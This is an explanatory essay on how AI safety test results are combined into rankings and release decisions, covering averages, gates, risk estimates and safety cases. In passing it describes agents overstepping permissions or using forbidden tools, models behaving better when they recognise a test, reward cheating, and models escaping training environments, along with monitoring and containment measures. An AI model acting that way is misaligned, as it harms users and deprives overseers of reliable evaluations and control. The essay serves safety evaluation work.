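A company can avoid the problem of scales by averaging ranks instead of scores. Take two models, X and Y, and five tests. X beats Y on three tests and Y beats X on two, so X has an average rank of 1.4 and Y has 1.6. Then a competitor releases Model Z:

| Test | X and Y only | With Z added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| 4 and 5 | Y, X | Y, Z, X |
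| Average rank of X | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average rank of Y | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Y now has the best average rank, although neither X nor Y has changed and X still beats Y on three of the five tests. Z, the new model, came between them on tests 4 and 5, so X dropped from second to third on both. Z changed the leader even though its own average rank, 2.6, is the worst of the three.

Removing the last-placed option can even reverse the order of the others. In an example the OECD cites, four countries are ranked on seven indicators and given points for each rank. The total points put them in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, but without *d* the order becomes *c*, *b*, *a*.

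The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used results from MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. For high school world history, it ranked 15 language models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and output length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. This happened because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. These are old models, and none of the metrics measures safety, but the reversals come from averaging ranks, so safety rankings made this way can reverse too.

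This means that a model's place can depend on which competitors the testers included. A developer could even improve its model's place by entering extra models. Averages of the original scores don't have this flaw, since adding Z leaves the averages of X and Y unchanged. But averages of min-max scaled scores do have it if the best and worst models set the ends of the scale.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

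It would be natural to look for a better way of combining ranks. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three models and two tests, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of test rankings.
- If every test ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each test orders those two models.
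- No single test always determines the overall order.

Averaging ranks violates the condition that the overall order of X and Y should depend only on how each test orders those two. A company that uses one benchmark as its headline metric violates the condition that no single test should decide the overall order. Arrow called such a test a "dictator".

Comparing models in pairs and letting the majority of tests decide violates the consistency condition. In Gordienko and colleagues' results for formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model ranks first. When they searched over sets of three metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

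The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't imply that every safety composite is arbitrary. An average of scores also uses the size of the differences between them. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) makes this distinction. A company can therefore avoid the theorem's result by averaging scores, provided it can defend the common scale and the weights.

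The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, but actual rankings may follow a pattern that avoids the problem. One such pattern is called single-peaked. Suppose models are lined up from the most cautious to the most permissive. A refusal test might rank a model at the cautious end highest, an over-refusal test one at the permissive end, and a test that penalises both errors one somewhere in the middle. If each test ranks models lower the further they are from its top-ranked model, majority comparisons among the three tests can't produce a cycle.

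Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. A developer can run the same check on its own safety tests before choosing a rule. Passing the check shows that majority voting will give a consistent order, but not that the tests measure the right things or should count equally.

The theorem is also about ranking three or more models. It doesn't apply when a company has to decide whether one model meets a fixed standard, although that decision has other difficulties, including compensation.

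### Why varied tests make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt examined how serious instability is in practice, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, covering language, coding and images. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differs between its component tests. Diversity is 1 minus Kendall's W, so 0 means the rankings are identical.

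They also measured how far the overall ranking could move after a change that shouldn't affect it. For the benchmarks that combine ranks, they took the top fifth of models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change the order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved half the greatest possible distance or more.

For benchmarks that average scores, researchers replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This squeezes the models' scores on that test closer together but shouldn't change their order. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed, the further its overall ranking could move. The correlation between this disagreement (diversity) and how far the ranking could move (sensitivity) was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. At most 12% of model pairs changed order on SuperGLUE, which had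 a diversity of 0.13, compared with 54% on OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82.

These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive change. Adding random answers to a test affects an average in the same way as reducing the test's weight, and their search could cut a weight to a hundredth of its original value or less, which few people would call an irrelevant change. But even with at least half the answers in every test left intact, one of OpenLLM's 100 models moved about 45 places in the ranking.

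The finding matters for safety because safety benchmarks disagree a lot. On this scale, the four agent benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study would have a diversity of 0.90, higher than OpenLLM's. The comparison is rough because only eleven models in that study had complete results, but it suggests that model rankings on a composite of those four benchmarks would depend heavily on the weights. A developer could get a more stable composite by choosing tests that agree with one another, but the composite would cover fewer kinds of harm. For a release decision, wider coverage usually matters more than a stable ranking, and the developer can show the instability by publishing a range of ranks.

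### Two published safety grades

The AILuminate grade from MLCommons compares a system's overall rate of rule-breaking with a reference system's. The overall rate is an average across hazard categories, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories. A system that breaks the rules on 12% of weapons prompts and never elsewhere has the same overall rate, 1%, as a system that breaks them on 1% of prompts in every category. If the reference rate is also 1%, both systems get the grade "Good", so a buyer who cares about weapons needs the results for that category.

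Converting rates into grades makes them easier to read but discards information. Systems at 0.51 and 1.49 times the reference rate are both graded "Good", though the second breaks rules almost three times as often. A change from 1.49 to 1.51 would lower the grade to "Fair".

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies rather than models, averages the assessments of seven experts who choose their own weights. Averaging reduces the influence of any one expert's unusual views, but the average doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A C might come from seven Cs or from a mix of Bs and Ds, which would justify different degrees of confidence.

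High grades can also offset low ones in the Index. On the usual American scale, an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. If the Index's six domains had equal weights, a company with five As and an F would average 3.3, about a B+. If the F were for preparing for catastrophic misuse, many readers would find the B+ misleading, so it helps to look at the separate domain grades.

The two measures also differ in how well an outsider can check them. AILuminate uses a fixed formula, so an auditor with access to the private prompts and the responses could recompute a grade. Nobody can recompute the Index from its 37 indicators with a formula, because the method includes experts' judgement. But experts can recognise when an impressive policy has no effect in practice, which a formula would miss.

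### The case for publishing a composite anyway

The OECD describes a long dispute between people who want a single summary figure and people who would stop at a good set of separate indicators. Opponents of a summary figure mainly object that the weights used to combine the indicators are arbitrary. Supporters answer that a summary figure can capture something real and gets the attention of journalists and policymakers. The OECD lists greater accountability among the advantages of summary figures.

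For release decisions, accountability is the strongest of these arguments. An executive who declares Model A safer than Model B after looking at their four scores has also weighted those scores, since B did much better on the audit. But nobody else can tell whether the audit counted for 25%, 5% or nothing. If the company publishes the scores and weights, a critic can work out that A leads only if the audit's weight is below about 31%, and can argue that it should be higher. A board can also see whether the weights changed after the results came in.

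This argument works only if the company publishes the components along with the composite. The OECD warns that an opaque composite can disguise serious failings and help people support a policy they had already chosen. A company that announced only A's score of 0.83 would be less accountable than one that published all four results and no average, because the public would not learn that A overstepped its permissions on 60% of tasks.

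Publishing the weights also doesn't make them right. A company can apply its formula honestly and still release a model that does something intolerable, if the formula lets good scores elsewhere make up for it. The OECD recommends treating composite scores as a starting point for discussion and breaking them down into their parts. For Model A, this would show the company the audit score of 0.40 and raise the question of whether any result on the other tests could justify accepting it.

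## Should the worst result decide?

If a company doesn't want good refusal scores to make up for Model A's poor audit, it can use the minimum rule, which gives each model its lowest score:

composite = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Under the minimum rule, model A gets 0.40, B 0.62 and C 0.72, so C ranks first. The arithmetic mean put A first and the geometric mean put B first, so the same twelve scores produce a different winner under each rule. Under the minimum rule, a high score on one measure can't offset a low score on another. Even a perfect refusal score wouldn't raise A's composite, which its developer can increase only by improving its audit result.

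The rule treats a score of 0.72 as equally bad on every test, which may be wrong. Suppose each audited task consists of ten actions, and the auditor reports the share of actions that stay within permissions instead of the share of tasks that do. If every action carries the same independent risk, A's 0.40 per task becomes 0.40^(1/10), or 0.91, per action, while B's score becomes 0.95 and C's 0.97. The lowest scores are now 0.91 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.74 for C, so A ranks first, although no model's behaviour has changed.

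The lowest score across tests with different scales therefore means little until someone ties each scale to a harm. A 5% failure rate might be a nuisance if the failures are unwanted calendar entries, and intolerable if they are instructions for making a pathogen. The company could rescale every test so that equal scores stand for roughly equal damage, but it may not have the estimates it needs. It is usually easier to keep the original scales and set a minimum acceptable score for each test.

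### Separate gates

A gate is a minimum score on one measure that a model must reach regardless of its other scores. Suppose the company requires 0.85 on refusal and on prompt injection, 0.80 on red-teaming and 0.60 on the audit. Model A fails the audit, model C fails the other three tests, and only model B passes. If the audit gate were 0.65, no model would pass. Averaging always produces a winner, but with gates the company can conclude that no model is good enough to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

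The case for gates, which set a separate minimum for each risk, is strongest when a harm is severe and irreversible. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, its protection of users' email does not help the victims. A weighted average lets a good privacy score offset a bad biology score, and the company may be unable to defend any choice of weights. With gates, biologists can set the minimum for biology without having to agree with the privacy team about how much privacy is worth. A failed gate also shows engineers what to repair.

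But with a gate, a model that scores 0.60 on the audit passes and one that scores 0.59 fails, even if the difference is due to chance and the second model is much better elsewhere. The gate also gives B's developer no reason to raise its audit score from 0.62 to 0.90. Someone has to justify the 0.60 threshold, for instance by weighing the harm from overstepped permissions against the benefits of release. And gates can't rank the models that pass them, so a buyer would need another measure to choose between those models.

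### Multiplying by a safety score

Another approach is to multiply a model's other results by its safety score. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in HarnessAudit, which tests agents together with their scaffold, or harness, including the messages that agents send one another. They ran ten combinations of model and harness on 210 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. They recorded every tool call and message, because an agent can give a correct answer after opening records it had no right to see. The score for each task is

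safety × (0.70 × completion + 0.15 × validity + 0.15 × stability).

Validity measures whether the agent took suitable steps, and stability measures how well it copes with problems such as prompt injection and broken tools. All the quantities run from 0 to 1. If safety is 0, the whole score is 0, however well the agent did the work.

Liu and colleagues call this a "multiplicative safety gate", but the safety score it multiplies by is the plain mean of three scores, for tool use, resource access and information flow. Each high-severity violation takes 0.30 off one of these scores, and each low-severity violation takes off 0.15. Suppose an agent does everything perfectly except that it once uses a forbidden tool, perhaps to make an unauthorized trade. One of the three scores falls to 0.70, but the mean falls only to 0.90, so the agent can still score 0.90 overall. Even an agent that scores 0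 for information flow can score 0.67 overall.

Averaging the three safety scores makes a large difference to the overall score. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 0.36 for tools, 0.14 for resources and 0.52 for information flow, which gave it a mean safety score of 0.34 and an overall score of 0.23. Using the lowest of the three instead of the mean would reduce the overall score to about 0.09, based on the published averages.

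Good work can also make up for unsafe conduct in the overall score. Kimi K2.6 did better than GLM 5V Turbo on all three safety scores, but its overall score was slightly lower (0.30 against 0.31) because GLM completed more of the work. A company that wants to screen out unsafe systems should set a minimum for each safety score, and could then use the product to rank the systems that pass.

Multiplication has an advantage over a strict pass-or-fail gate. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, more than half of the agents working on a task committed at least one violation. A gate that allowed no violations would fail nearly every run, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a new version was better.

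### How often gates block a safe model

Each gate adds a chance of blocking a model by mistake. A false alarm occurs when a test fails a model that is in fact safe enough. If *n* independent tests each have a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a safe model fails at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If ten independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that a safe model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With forty tests, it is 87%. These figures apply to a model that is only just safe enough, since a model that comfortably exceeds every standard would have a lower false-alarm rate on each test.

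A company can reduce false alarms in several ways, but most also affect how often it misses a real danger. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, only one of the ten tests covers it, and this test catches it 80% of the time. The table assumes normally distributed measurement errors. The last column gives the chance that the relevant test misses the flaw, without accounting for the chance that another test blocks the model by luck.

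| Rule | Chance of blocking a safe model | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tests, 5% false alarms each | 40% | 20% |
| Same tests, but with errors correlated at 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| Independent tests, 0.5% false alarms each | 5% | 54% |
| 0.5% false alarms each and 1.9 times as many trials | 5% | 20% |
| 5% false alarms each, blocking only if a retest also fails | 2.5% | 36% |

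Tests that share a judge or a set of prompts tend to make the same errors. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the ten tests would raise false alarms together, and the company would block a safe model only 5% of the time. But correlation makes a second test less useful as a backup. Two tests that cover the same flaw both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors are perfectly correlated. A company that wants a backup for its most important test should choose one with a different judge and method.

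Requiring stronger evidence before a test can fail a model cuts false alarms sharply, but the test then misses the flaw more than half the time. Nearly doubling the number of trials restores the original 80% detection rate. That may be easy for an automated benchmark, but it is much harder for an outside team with only four days to test the model.

Retesting works because a safe model is unlikely to fail twice by chance. But the test then has to catch a real flaw twice, which happens only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). A retest also doesn't help if the judge misreads the same answers again. The company should fix the number of retests in advance. If it allows five attempts and accepts any pass, a flawed model will get through 67% of the time. A clean retest should not cancel a failure that the transcript proves.

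These choices can differ between gates. A company could accept frequent false alarms on a pathogen test, where a miss could be catastrophic, and require a retest before blocking a model for crude jokes.

### Guardrail metrics and the burden of proof

Companies that run websites face a similar problem in online experiments. They show a new version of a product to some users, chosen at random, and the old version to the rest. They want the new version to improve one metric, such as purchases, without doing much damage to others, called guardrail metrics, such as crashes or loading time.

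Requiring evidence that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a stated margin is safer than blocking a new version only when there is statistically significant evidence of damage. Under the second rule, almost any version would pass a small experiment, because a small experiment could rarely produce such evidence. Under the safer rule, if each guardrail uses the usual 5% error rate, a version that exceeds one of the margins has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many guardrails there are. However, good versions often fail. If an acceptable version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

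A developer who thinks an AI model must pass too many safety gates may instead need more trials per gate. Suppose each gate requires 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail one such gate 26% of the time and at least one of ten about 95% of the time. With 1,000 trials per gate, the model could fail up to four trials and still pass. It would then fail a single gate only 0.4% of the time and at least one of ten about 4% of the time.

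### One out, all out

When any test can block a release, people who want the release have a reason to oppose new tests. In the earlier example, an eleventh test would raise the chance of blocking a safe model from 40% to 43%, even if it covered a serious harm that the company had never tested for. Averaging the results weakens this incentive, because a new test lowers a model's average only if the model scores below its current average on that test.

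The EU's Water Framework Directive, the main European law on the condition of rivers, lakes and groundwater, uses a strict minimum rule known as "one out, all out". The European Environmental Bureau (2023), a network of campaign groups, explains that surface water has good status only if it meets both ecological and chemical standards. The ecological standard covers biological quality, pollutants, natural flow and physical features, and according to WISE Freshwater's *Ecological status of surface water*, failing on any one of these rules out good status.

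In 2021, only 39.6% of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status, according to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*. The figure doesn't show how close the others came. A river that used to fail on five parameters and now fails on one still doesn't have good status. Water News Europe's *European river basin organisations plea for revision 'One out all out' principle* reports that a draft declaration by river basin organisations asked for the rule to be revised to better reflect progress and remove its "demobilizing effect".

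The organisations are right that a single pass or fail can hide improvement. But they have an interest in looking more successful, and the European Environment Agency says that ecological status is still declining, so hidden progress is at most part of the explanation. Publishing the result for each parameter would show any improvement without weakening the standard.

A May 2026 revision of the EU's water law partly does this (WAM, *New legislation enters into force to strengthen protection of water in EU*, 2026). According to the Council of the European Union's *Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), countries will report biological monitoring data every three years and will still report overall status every six years. The statement lists no change to "one out, all out".

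The revision also suggests a way to add new tests. A river could lose its good status when a pollutant is added to the list, even if the water hasn't changed, so countries can have until 2039, and in some cases longer, to comply with the standards for newly listed substances. Countries must also spend two years trying out a method that detects the biological effects of oestrogen-like substances, but the results won't count towards a river's status in that reporting cycle.

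An AI company could introduce a safety test in the same way. It could run the test on several models without letting the results block a release, measure the false-alarm rate, and then, from a date fixed in advance, block any model that fails. The trial period should be short if the harm it tests for is severe, because until the trial ends the company could release a model that fails badly.

### How Euro NCAP awards its stars

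Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, adds up points within each area of safety and sets minimum scores for each area. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car normally needs at least 80 points in every area for five stars, and at least 70 for four stars. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average of the four areas, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

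Autotouring (2026) reports that the BMW iX3 scored 73 for safe driving, 82 for crash avoidance, 86 for crash protection and 95 for post-crash safety. It got five stars because Euro NCAP has temporarily lowered the minimums for the first two areas, to 60 and 70 in 2026. Under the full standard, which applies from 2028, the same scores would earn four stars. The car's weighted average is 83.5, so a rule that required only an average of 80 would give it five stars in either year.

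Even with the minimums, a good result can offset a bad one within the same area. The iX3 scored 17% for protecting the pelvis of a pedestrian or cyclist, but did well enough in side and frontal impacts to reach 86 for crash protection. Euro NCAP limits this with extra rules it calls backstops. For example, a car can't get five stars if it gets the worst rating, red, for any part of an occupant's body that the rule covers. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the rule applies only if every test point for that part of the body is red. An AI company that averages several tests before applying a gate would also need a separate minimum for any test on which it considers a bad result intolerable.

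Euro NCAP also lets a car that falls short in one of the first three areas use up to five surplus points from a neighbouring area. Under the full standard, a car with 77 for safe driving and 85 for crash avoidance could therefore still get five stars. This is mainly meant to make the ratings more stable, but Euro NCAP also points out that technologies in neighbouring areas can address similar crashes. By the same reasoning, an AI company might let a strong filter make up for slightly weak refusals, since both can stop the same harmful request. Neither would stop an agent from overstepping its permissions on a harmless task, so the audit would need its own gate.

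## Can a risk estimate or a safety case replace the score?

A gate treats every failure on a test alike, whether the test is nearly always right or often wrong. A company could instead combine all its results into an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, giving more weight to more reliable tests. The estimate would still be a single number, but it would describe harm rather than test performance. Or the company could write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

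### From conflicting results to one probability

Suppose a company thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance its new model is dangerous, meaning that release would lead to serious harm. The model passes a safety benchmark, but an outside auditor reports a serious problem. The company believes a dangerous model passes this benchmark 40% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. It also believes the auditor reports serious problems in 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These figures are invented. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models.

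| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 |
| Pass the benchmark | 40 | 810 |
| Pass the benchmark and get an adverse audit | 24 | 81 |

Of the 105 models with this pair of results, 24 are dangerous, so the probability is about 23%. The benchmark result alone would have given about 5%, and the audit alone 40%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and each result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its chance if the model is safe:

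odds after testing = 1/9 × 0.40/0.90 × 0.60/0.10 = 8/27.

Odds of 8 to 27 are a probability of 8/35, or 23%. If a dangerous model passes the benchmark as often as a safe one, perhaps because it recognises the test and behaves well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass leaves the odds unchanged. The probability is then 40%, as it would be without the benchmark.

### When is the probability low enough?

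To turn a probability into a decision, the company has to compare what it would gain and lose. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Withholding the model counts as zero. Release is better on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means when

p < B / (B + L).

If the loss is three times the benefit, the release threshold is 25%. At a risk of 23% the company should release the model, and at 40% it should not. The 23% estimate rises to the threshold if dangerous models pass the benchmark 45% of the time instead of 40%. The company would therefore have to know that pass rate to within five percentage points to make the decision.

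Restricting access may be better than either full release or no release. Suppose offering the model only to selected customers would bring 40% of the benefit and risk 20% of the loss. At a probability of 23%, the expected gain from restricted access is about 0.17B, nearly twice the 0.09B from full release. At 40%, restricted access breaks even, while full release has an expected loss of 0.6B.

The threshold is much lower for catastrophic harms, about 0.1% if the loss is 1,000 times the benefit. Starting from a 10% chance of danger, the company would need evidence about 111 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A pass on the benchmark in the example is only 2.25 times as likely from a safe model, so the company would need six independent passes and no adverse audit.

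### Tests that share a weakness

Six passes provide that much evidence only if the tests are independent among dangerous models and among safe ones. If the company in the example runs a second benchmark with the same pass rates and the model passes again, multiplying the odds of danger by 0.40/0.90 a second time lowers the probability of danger from 23% to 12%, well below the 25% threshold.

But if both benchmarks use similar prompts and the same judge, a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass the other. Perhaps 90% of the dangerous models that passed the first benchmark also pass the second, compared with 95% of the safe ones. The correct ratio for the second pass is then 0.90/0.95, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 22%.

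Ignoring dependence can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If dangerous models that pass the benchmark are also harder for auditors to catch, the auditor might catch only 30% of them instead of 60%. An adverse audit after a benchmark pass would then raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 13% rather than 23%.

A developer can estimate some of these rates by deliberately training dangerous models and running every test on them. These models may be easier to catch than models that become dangerous by accident, so the developer should treat the measured detection rates as likely overestimates.

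One strong test can be worth more than several weak ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose trials in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as web search. The result is the harmful capability uplift ratio,

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters, such as a fivefold increase, 95% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result would then be 19 times as likely from a model that gives no help as from one with a fivefold effect. In the example, a clean result from such a trial alone would lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.6%.

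These trials take months, and participants work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial as a spot check or when the prediction exceeds a set limit. Such predictions would need regular checking because a new model may differ from the old ones in ways the benchmarks don't measure. The ratio also doesn't show how large the danger is. The share of people who succeed rises fivefold whether it goes from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, but the second increase adds 100 times as many successes.

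### From failure rates to expected harm

Most safety benchmarks provide little of what a risk estimate needs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled justification for their scale. The researchers object to calling a failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because the rate describes performance on chosen prompts. They want benchmarks to follow safety engineering, which treats risk as severity times likelihood and includes uncertainty in the estimate.

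They first multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and takes the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula. Its values for violence and sexual content differ from the published results, which don't match the formula.

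| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates are all fairly high, but the model would let through about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm. The estimate still needs a severity for each category, because one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories. It also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, which would be false for a persistent attacker.

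The review includes a fuller estimate, of a company's yearly liability for copyright infringement. It multiplies a 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark by the share of requests that try to exploit the failure (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year. Replacing the average damages with the review's high-severity figure of $2.9 million per case raises it to about $1.25 million, with no change in the model's benchmark score. The researchers present the calculation as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and it is useful mainly for showing which inputs matter.

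A risk estimate can also rank products differently from a safety score. The researchers tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises and estimated each product's total potential harm. For suicide attempts that result in injury, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5. But they assumed that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers, so the potential harm per conversation was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total would be more useful to a health authority deciding where to act first, and the figure per conversation to a parent choosing a chatbot.

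### Risk thresholds and the nuclear example

A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than limits on a model's capabilities but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on capability limits when making decisions.

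Risk thresholds are hard to apply because the risk they allow can be too small to measure in a trial. Suppose a company will accept at most one additional attack per 1,000 years and expects ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Even if nobody could succeed without the model, a trial would need about 30,000 participants, none of whom succeed, to confirm that the increase is that small. The company would have to infer the risk from other evidence, such as which steps of the attack the model can help with.

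A threshold also needs a justification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, looked mainly at the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and listed the lack of rigorous justification for specific quantitative thresholds as one of six main measurement problems. A company can use the formula B/(B + L) to justify a threshold, but people outside the company may bear most of the loss while the company collects most of the benefit. A company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high.

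Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with a risk estimate called core damage frequency. It is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would seriously damage the fuel in the core. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each happens. They then work out the chance that every relevant backup fails, allowing for causes that could disable several backups at once, such as a flood. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average.

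The Commission doesn't base decisions on this number alone. When a plant's owner proposes a change, the Commission's staff consider how much the change would raise the core damage frequency. They also consider how the owner would monitor the effects, and whether the plant would still meet regulations, have adequate safety margins and keep several layers of protection in case one fails. The Commission calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based".

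AI companies have even more reason to be cautious with such numbers. They lack the long records nuclear engineers have of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and a model, unlike a pump, may behave better when it is being tested. But a company could still use the estimate as regulators do, by refusing to release a model whose estimated risk is above a limit and requiring separate evidence about safeguards and monitoring even when the estimate is below it.

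### How a safety case deals with a conflict

A safety case combines the estimate, the test results and the reasons for trusting them in one argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that such cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledge that more work is needed before they can substantially inform decisions about AI.

The case begins with a claim about safety "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For the invented Model A, which overstepped its permissions on 60% of audited tasks, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe as an office assistant with access to users' email and calendars. The developer would have to support several smaller claims, including that the assistant rarely does anything its user hasn't authorised. The audit contradicts that claim,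 so the developer has to respond in one of these ways:

- show that the audit doesn't apply, for instance because the auditor tested an earlier version;
- add a safeguard, such as software that blocks any action outside the user's permissions, and provide evidence that it works;
- narrow the claim, for instance by releasing the model only as a chatbot without access to email or calendars;
- withhold the model.

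The main advantage of a safety case over an average is that an unexplained contradiction leaves the safety case visibly incomplete. Model A's mean score of 0.83 includes the bad audit with no explanation. The developer's explanation may also be more useful than any score, since it can identify a specific repair or restriction.

A safety case is less useful for comparing products. Two developers may make sound arguments for different uses, and a buyer can't rank the arguments as easily as two scores.

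It can also be hard to decide what a safety case for a general-purpose model should cover. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to address risks they can't control. They then usually limit the argument to specified conditions and intended use. An AI model is difficult to fit into this scheme because people use it for purposes the developer never planned, and some deliberately misuse it. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems.

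### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A model can also do harm before release, if it escapes its training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

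According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three main parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should check training data for flaws that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the closed environment it works in, then repair the weaknesses they find.
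- **Monitoring.** A live system should look for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run before it does harm. Developers should keep records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. A persuasive safety case therefore wouldn't be enough to keep a run going after an unanswered alert.

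The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal is far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is that it relies on listing risks. A developer can address every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody thought to include. The review of 210 benchmarks gives this worry some support. It found that 170 of them test only for predefined, known risks and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

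### Invented precision and motivated argument

The 23% figure depends on the 10% starting estimate, which the company chose largely by judgement. Starting from 5% gives 12%, and starting from 20% gives 40%. Critics can fairly say that such a figure is a guess presented as a measurement.

The company can report the full range of estimates, 12% to 40%, and compare all of it with the threshold. If the loss from a dangerous release is 20 times the benefit, the threshold is about 5%. The whole range is above that, so the company should withhold the model without trying to settle the starting figure. If the loss is three times the benefit, the threshold is 25%, which falls within the range, and the company needs better evidence or a more limited release. Refusing to state a probability wouldn't remove the guess, because a company that releases the model when the loss is three times the benefit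 is acting as if the probability were below 25%.

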